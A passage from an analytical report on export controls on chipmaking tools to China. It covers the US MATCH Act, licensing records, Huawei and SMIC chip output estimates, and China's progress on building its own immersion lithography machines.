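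The legal argument is weaker for the machines at the centre of the dispute. Both governments had already put some tools under licence, and the committee acknowledges that they also restricted some exports by end user. Since September 2024, every NXT:1980i bound for China has needed a Dutch licence, so the Dutch government can refuse one for any buyer it distrusts. Control of that model now depends on how strictly the government uses this power. A lack of legal powers better explains why servicing and unlisted tools remain uncontrolled.

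The allies also claim the right to judge the risk for themselves. A US listing reflects an American assessment, sometimes based on intelligence that other governments may not have or may interpret differently. Dutch law assigns the decision to the Dutch government, so a minister who treated every US listing as binding would be handing that decision to the United States.

The United States also chose to leave the gap open. Its new foreign direct product rules (FDPRs) of December 2024 exempted Japan and the Netherlands, although the committee considered it "straightforward" to cover their machines. The exemption may have been a sensible concession in return for cooperation, but it makes it hard to blame the allies alone for sales that the United States believed it could stop.

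The US licensing record is also embarrassing for American critics. The committee obtained figures from two unnamed toolmakers on their requests to export to SMIC and its affiliates.

| Outcome of US licence applications | Toolmaker 1, Jan 2021–Dec 2024 | Toolmaker 2, Jan 2021–Sept 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 |
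| Total | 196 | 66 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than half of the applications and about 85% of those it decided. SMIC was by then on the Entity List, but the licensing policy presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below. An etching tool that can make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips is not uniquely required for either, so the policy left such tools to case-by-case review.

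The committee thinks the approved items were very likely not advanced equipment, but its data did not specify the items. The counts also don't measure value, since a licence may cover anything from a spare part to a production line. American sales to restricted companies fell over the same period, so a high approval rate did not mean unrestricted trade. The approvals do show that the US government also saw reasons to supply the mature-chip business of a company it had listed.

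### The MATCH Act

The committee's leaders warned the Japanese and Dutch governments in private letters in October 2024 that controls lose their effect if they take a year or more to update. A year later the committee recommended country-wide controls, which would remove the need to trace links between Chinese companies. It wanted them to cover older immersion machines and every tool able to process 300 mm wafers, the size that advanced fabs and many mature ones use. If the allies did not agree, the committee said, the United States should impose the controls through a foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

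The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), a bipartisan bill from April 2026, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China and limit the servicing of those already there. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, after which the United States would apply a foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to their companies' products.

Since the Netherlands already requires a licence for every immersion machine sent to China, the bill would mainly stop it from granting one. That would close the gap created by unlisted affiliates, because no Chinese company could buy the machines. It would also cut off mature fabs with no known link to Huawei or the military, which all three governments had previously tried to spare.

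The 150-day period is in tension with the complaint that allied controls came too late, since it is more than twice as long as the interval between publication and enforcement of the final Dutch and Japanese rules in 2023. A longer period gives diplomats more time but also gives buyers more warning. New orders would probably not arrive in time, given ASML's past delivery times, but the company could still ship machines already on order.

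Congress has since softened the bill. It would now require American officials to negotiate with key allies before the government imposes controls on foreign products, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*, a report in the Saudi business publication الاقتصادية. Toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines, whereas an earlier version would have banned such servicing. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the 150-day period remains. How much the servicing change matters will depend on how readily Washington grants permission.

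By July 2026 supporters were trying to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two measures on AI chips. The defence bill is useful for this because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three measures in the final text. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who had not previously signalled support, gave the last approval they needed, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of 4 December Congress had neither released nor passed the final bill, though الاقتصادية reported that negotiators expected to publish it within days. The White House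 often seeks final changes at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, kept a different chip measure out of the defence bill.

### The allies' response

The Dutch government has rejected the MATCH Act, telling Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. It objects on grounds of both sovereignty and economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The sovereignty objection is about who decides, so it would stand even if the Dutch agreed that a particular machine should not go to China. Digitimes reported that members of the Dutch parliament backed the government in November and that some called for protective measures at European level.

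The EU has two laws it could use to counter the MATCH Act. Its blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with listed foreign laws, though the European Commission would first have to add the MATCH Act to the list. Its anti-coercion instrument permits tariffs and other trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to force a policy change. The blocking statute could hurt ASML as much as help it, since the company depends on American parts and customers and might have to break either European or American law.

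Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is close to everything ASML expects to sell to China in 2026, so it looks like an upper limit, particularly if dry machines stay on sale and Washington permits some servicing. In November 2022, Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, was calmer about losing the market, saying that if China were excluded, "the fabs would be built somewhere else", and ASML's outlook for 2030 would not change much. Zhang reported that the company now also argues that the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines.

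Japan's Tokyo Electron, unlike ASML, competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials in its main business, so it could win sales from any Chinese customer that American rules bar those two companies from supplying. Matching Japanese controls would remove that advantage and expose Tokyo Electron to the same loss of Chinese business as its American competitors, at a time when Chinese toolmakers are already taking some of its sales.

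## Chip teardowns and output estimates: what the machines made possible

In August 2023, before most of the machines from the 2023–2024 buying surge had arrived, Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm chip made in China. Chinese fabs have since made more of these chips and somewhat better ones. Huawei's output of AI chips is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, and a shortage of memory has limited it more than a shortage of lithography machines.

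### The Mate 60 chip

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and measures their layers, opened Huawei's Mate 60 Pro soon after its launch and identified the processor as a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. Huawei's design subsidiary designed the chip, and SMIC made it with its N+2 process, according to Gregory Allen's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published by CSIS. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, concluded that American export controls were failing.

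The teardown is good evidence of SMIC's capability. The chip came from a phone on general sale, so SMIC was making it in quantity, not just as a laboratory sample. But a teardown can't reveal yield or cost, because a working chip looks the same whether the fab throws away two thirds of its chips or a tenth. It also can't show how many chips SMIC made, so Allen relied on Huawei's sales projections, which implied about 20 million phones with 7 nm chips in 2023, and on industry analysts, who expected up to 60 million in 2024.

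Machines bought during the surge can hardly explain the phone processor. SMIC had been making a 7 nm cryptocurrency-mining chip since July 2021, according to the customer quoted in SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* (2022). That chip was only 19 mm² and lacked the dense memory that makes a phone processor harder to produce. Allen argued that SMIC mainly needed more skill with its existing equipment, not necessarily more equipment. SMIC had been working on N+2 since early 2020.

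Most of the surge also came too late to have helped make the chips in the first phones. Even TSMC needs about three months to turn a blank wafer into a finished chip at a similar node, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. SMIC must therefore have started making those chips by about May 2023, when the surge had barely begun.

Allen still concluded that the Dutch and Japanese controls were needed earlier. But to stop this chip, they would have had to start before mid-2021, over a year before the first American rule. He also reported that SMIC kept receiving foreign technical advice after October 2022 from people who were not "US persons". Only a wider allied rule covering services as well as machines would have stopped that.

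### Larger chips and yield

SMIC has since moved to a denser process, N+3, which also uses DUV. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found it in a newer Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030. The research group Epoch AI puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. TechInsights expected low yields if SMIC used N+3 for data-centre AI chips, because those chips are much larger than phone chips.

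Larger chips have lower yields because defects land more or less at random across a wafer. If there are D defects per square centimetre and a chip has an area of A square centimetres, the chance that it has no defect is roughly e^(−DA). Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. An 800 mm² chip made on the same line would have a yield of only 12%.

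Huawei seems to have designed its newest AI chip with smaller dies, or pieces of silicon, so that more of them would be usable. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, contains two dies of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950 of 2026, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process, has two of about 400 mm². SMIC's real defect rate is not public, but at Epoch AI's example rate, the change would raise the share of usable dies from about 18% to 35%.

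### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's Ascend chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of the chips that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at 805,000, based on Huawei's stock of dies, SMIC's capacity and yield, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

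| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | None given | Official assessment |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM | Dies, SMIC capacity and HBM |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Each source of memory, matched to a chip model |

The two forecasts for 2026 are closer than they look, because Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support only about 240,000 chips, almost as many as Patel and colleagues predicted. Another 750,000 would use slower memory instead of HBM, and the remaining 510,000 would depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Huawei kept its chip output up partly by accepting a chip that suits fewer tasks.

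The 2025 total is weak evidence of what DUV machines in China produced, because Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls. A 910C uses two dies and the older 910B uses one. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that Huawei needed at most 2.2 million working dies across 2024 and 2025, or about 2.8 million if it lost a fifth of them in packaging. SMIC supplied some, but TSMC's dies could have covered both years. Output in 2026 is a better test of China's own fabs, since the Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC.

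Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, each far more powerful than Huawei's. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or up to about 6% within the estimate's range. These figures are based on paper specifications, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice. Huawei admitted at its September 2026 conference that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

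### How many wafers one machine supports

A rough calculation shows how many immersion machines SMIC needs for its advanced chips. It uses the NXT:1980Di, a version of the NXT:1980i.

1. **Speed:** the machine exposes 275 wafers an hour, according to de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016), in *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes*.
2. **Availability:** it is ready to run 97% of the time, the minimum that ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* advertises. Over a 30-day month, that allows about 192,000 exposures.
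3. **Lost time:** a real fab also waits for wafers, changes masks and repeats failed exposures. Assuming that it achieves 70% of the maximum leaves about 134,000.
4. **Exposures per wafer:** a 7 nm wafer needs 34 immersion steps. This figure is a forecast from about 2014 by ASML's Martin van den Brink, quoted in *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*, a thread on the AnandTech forum.

Dividing 134,000 by 34 gives about 4,000 wafers a month for each machine. The last assumption is the weakest, because SMIC's process may differ from the one van den Brink had in mind. If SMIC needs 50% more steps, the estimate falls to about 2,600.

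Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Those volumes would require about 11, 15 and 20 immersion machines if each machine handles 4,000 wafers a month, or about 17, 23 and 31 if each handles 2,600.

China has many more machines than that. According to its accounts, ASML sold 81 immersion machines worldwide in 2022, 125 in 2023 and 129 in 2024. Based on the House Select Committee's percentages, about 21, 56 and 90 of these went to China, or 167 in total. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives a figure of about 180 DUV machines imported in 2021–2024, which fits that total if it counts only immersion machines.

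The number of immersion machines in China therefore does not limit its advanced output, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three. This supports the defenders' case, because most of the machines must be used for something else. It also makes diversion a more serious worry, because moving ten machines from mature to advanced production could support another 40,000 wafers a month, nearly SMIC's whole advanced capacity in 2025, and ten machines are too few to notice in the sales totals.

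### What limits output

SMIC also appears, on paper, to have enough wafers. At the yields used above, and with a fifth of dies lost in packaging, the 1.5 million Ascend chips of 2026 would take about 11,000 wafers a month. Sixty million phone chips would take another 16,000. The total is less than half of the 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have.

In practice, wafers seem scarcer than the output estimates imply. TrendForce warned that competition for SMIC's N+2 capacity could sharply limit Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. Either SMIC's yields are worse than in Epoch AI's example or its capacity is smaller than SemiAnalysis thought. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package.

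Memory is the tighter limit on output. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. Huawei owes much of the HBM it did have to a notice period in the US rules of December 2024, which also covered memory. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in the four weeks before those rules took full effect, according to the same SemiAnalysis estimate.

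The equipment surge may matter most for AI through memory. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory (DRAM), stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to join the Entity List, according to Patel and colleagues. It is now expanding production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028. HBM is made by stacking memory chips, which requires etching tiny vertical holes through them for the wiring. Epoch AI lists Lam's tools for this step as controlled but Tokyo Electron's as uncontrolled, so critics can point to a specific gap in Japan's rules that is relevant to the memory bottleneck.

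Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach only about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM. By then the performance of each chip will matter more, and SMIC can't raise it quickly without EUV machines.

### Mature chips

Most of the growth in Chinese chipmaking has been outside advanced chips. SEMI forecast in 2024 that Chinese chipmakers would expand capacity by 15% that year and 14% the next, to 10.1 million wafers a month, almost a third of the world's total. That figure is in 200 mm wafers and includes every kind of chip, including memory. SMIC's 45,000 advanced wafers are 300 mm across, so they equal about 100,000 of the smaller ones, or 1% of the Chinese total.

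This fits ASML's own account that demand for mainstream logic chips was still the main driver of its sales in China in 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware article quoted on Slashdot. Goldman Sachs expects China's spending on wafer-fab equipment to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, as reported in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

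But a fab's purpose can change. Industry sources told Allen that chipmakers can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment when they move from 14 nm and above to 10 nm and below. In *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, ASML markets one current version of the older immersion model for both advanced and mature chips.

The buyers' identities add to the doubt. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of fabs spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest customer. Some of those fabs were not subject to export controls. If they start making advanced chips in volume, the critics will have been right about a large part of the surge. So far, though, the chips examined have come from SMIC and TSMC.

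### Earlier and wider controls

Imposing the 2023 Dutch rule in October 2022, without broadening it, would probably have made little difference to China's advanced chipmaking capacity today. Chinese fabs would have gone without some of ASML's best immersion machines, whose more precise alignment may have helped yields, but they could have switched to the older NXT:1980i a year earlier. Just 20 or 30 NXT:1980i machines can support all of SMIC's planned advanced production.

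A ban by all three governments on tools, parts and servicing for the whole of China would have had a larger effect. SMIC would have struggled to add advanced lines however many lithography machines it owned. In 2023, industry experts told Allen that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment in a 7 nm fab. YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage memory, had to abandon a planned 232-layer product, at least for a time, after the October 2022 controls. A countrywide ban would also have stopped the mature fabs that make up most of China's chip industry.

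SemiAnalysis has become less dismissive of the controls. In its 2025 report, it complained that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American rules six months late or never, and that Chinese companies used the gap to rush in years' worth of orders. But it found that the controls had effectively limited China's chip production, chiefly through limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Self-reliance and Chinese DUV machines

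Defenders of the sales, including ASML's Roger Dassen and some at CSIS, argue that bans speed up Chinese toolmaking. A fab that can't buy from ASML has a reason to give its orders and, just as important, its test wafers to a Chinese rival. YMTC seems to be an example. American companies supplied about half of its equipment before the 2022 restrictions, and it is now moving towards fabs that use mostly Chinese tools.

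Allen and the House Select Committee on the CCP reply that Beijing's drive for chip self-sufficiency began before the export controls. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, and a 2015 government roadmap called for Chinese immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. By 2021, YMTC had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain. The committee adds that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much money as they can use, so further bans would not make Beijing try harder.

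That reply is convincing about the government's intentions but less so about the timing. Allen himself says self-sufficiency became a top national security priority only after the United States acted against the telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. The drive therefore predates the controls on DUV machines, but its urgency is partly a result of earlier American controls.

The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese chipmakers had little interest in Chinese lithography machines while they could buy from ASML. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, has sold almost none of its 90 nm machines. Sales of Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools, by contrast, jumped as controls pushed fabs towards them. Bans therefore probably speed up adoption of Chinese tools, even if they don't change Beijing's goals. But continued sales of foreign machines also help Chinese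 toolmakers, by giving engineers machines to take apart. China's EUV prototype reportedly contains parts from older ASML machines. It produces light but had made no working chip by late 2025.

China is moving its own immersion machines from testing to production. SMIC began testing one from the start-up Yuliangsheng in 2025 (van Gerven, *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool*, 2025). It was designed for 28 nm chips, though it might be able to make 7 nm chips with multiple patterning. A source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, started producing immersion machines in July 2026 with staff from Yuliangsheng and SMEE (The Straits Times, 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*). Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

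Reuters described the first deliveries as still to come, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported a day later that Aishengna had delivered five machines. The machines need more testing and remain far behind ASML's, and some critical parts still come from Japan. In November SMEE claimed that Chinese suppliers made over 90% of the key components in its own machines for chip fabs, and that these were entering volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

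Twenty-five machines could support all of SMIC's planned advanced capacity if they worked as well as the NXT:1980i. The bank UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years. The AI Futures Project, writing in June 2026 before the Aishengna news, expected machines good enough for large-scale 7 nm production only in the mid-2030s. UBS was forecasting when China could build many immersion machines, which is easier than matching the performance ASML had reached by 2015. Until Chinese machines reach that level, SMIC's advanced production depends on the ASML machines it already has and can keep in repair.
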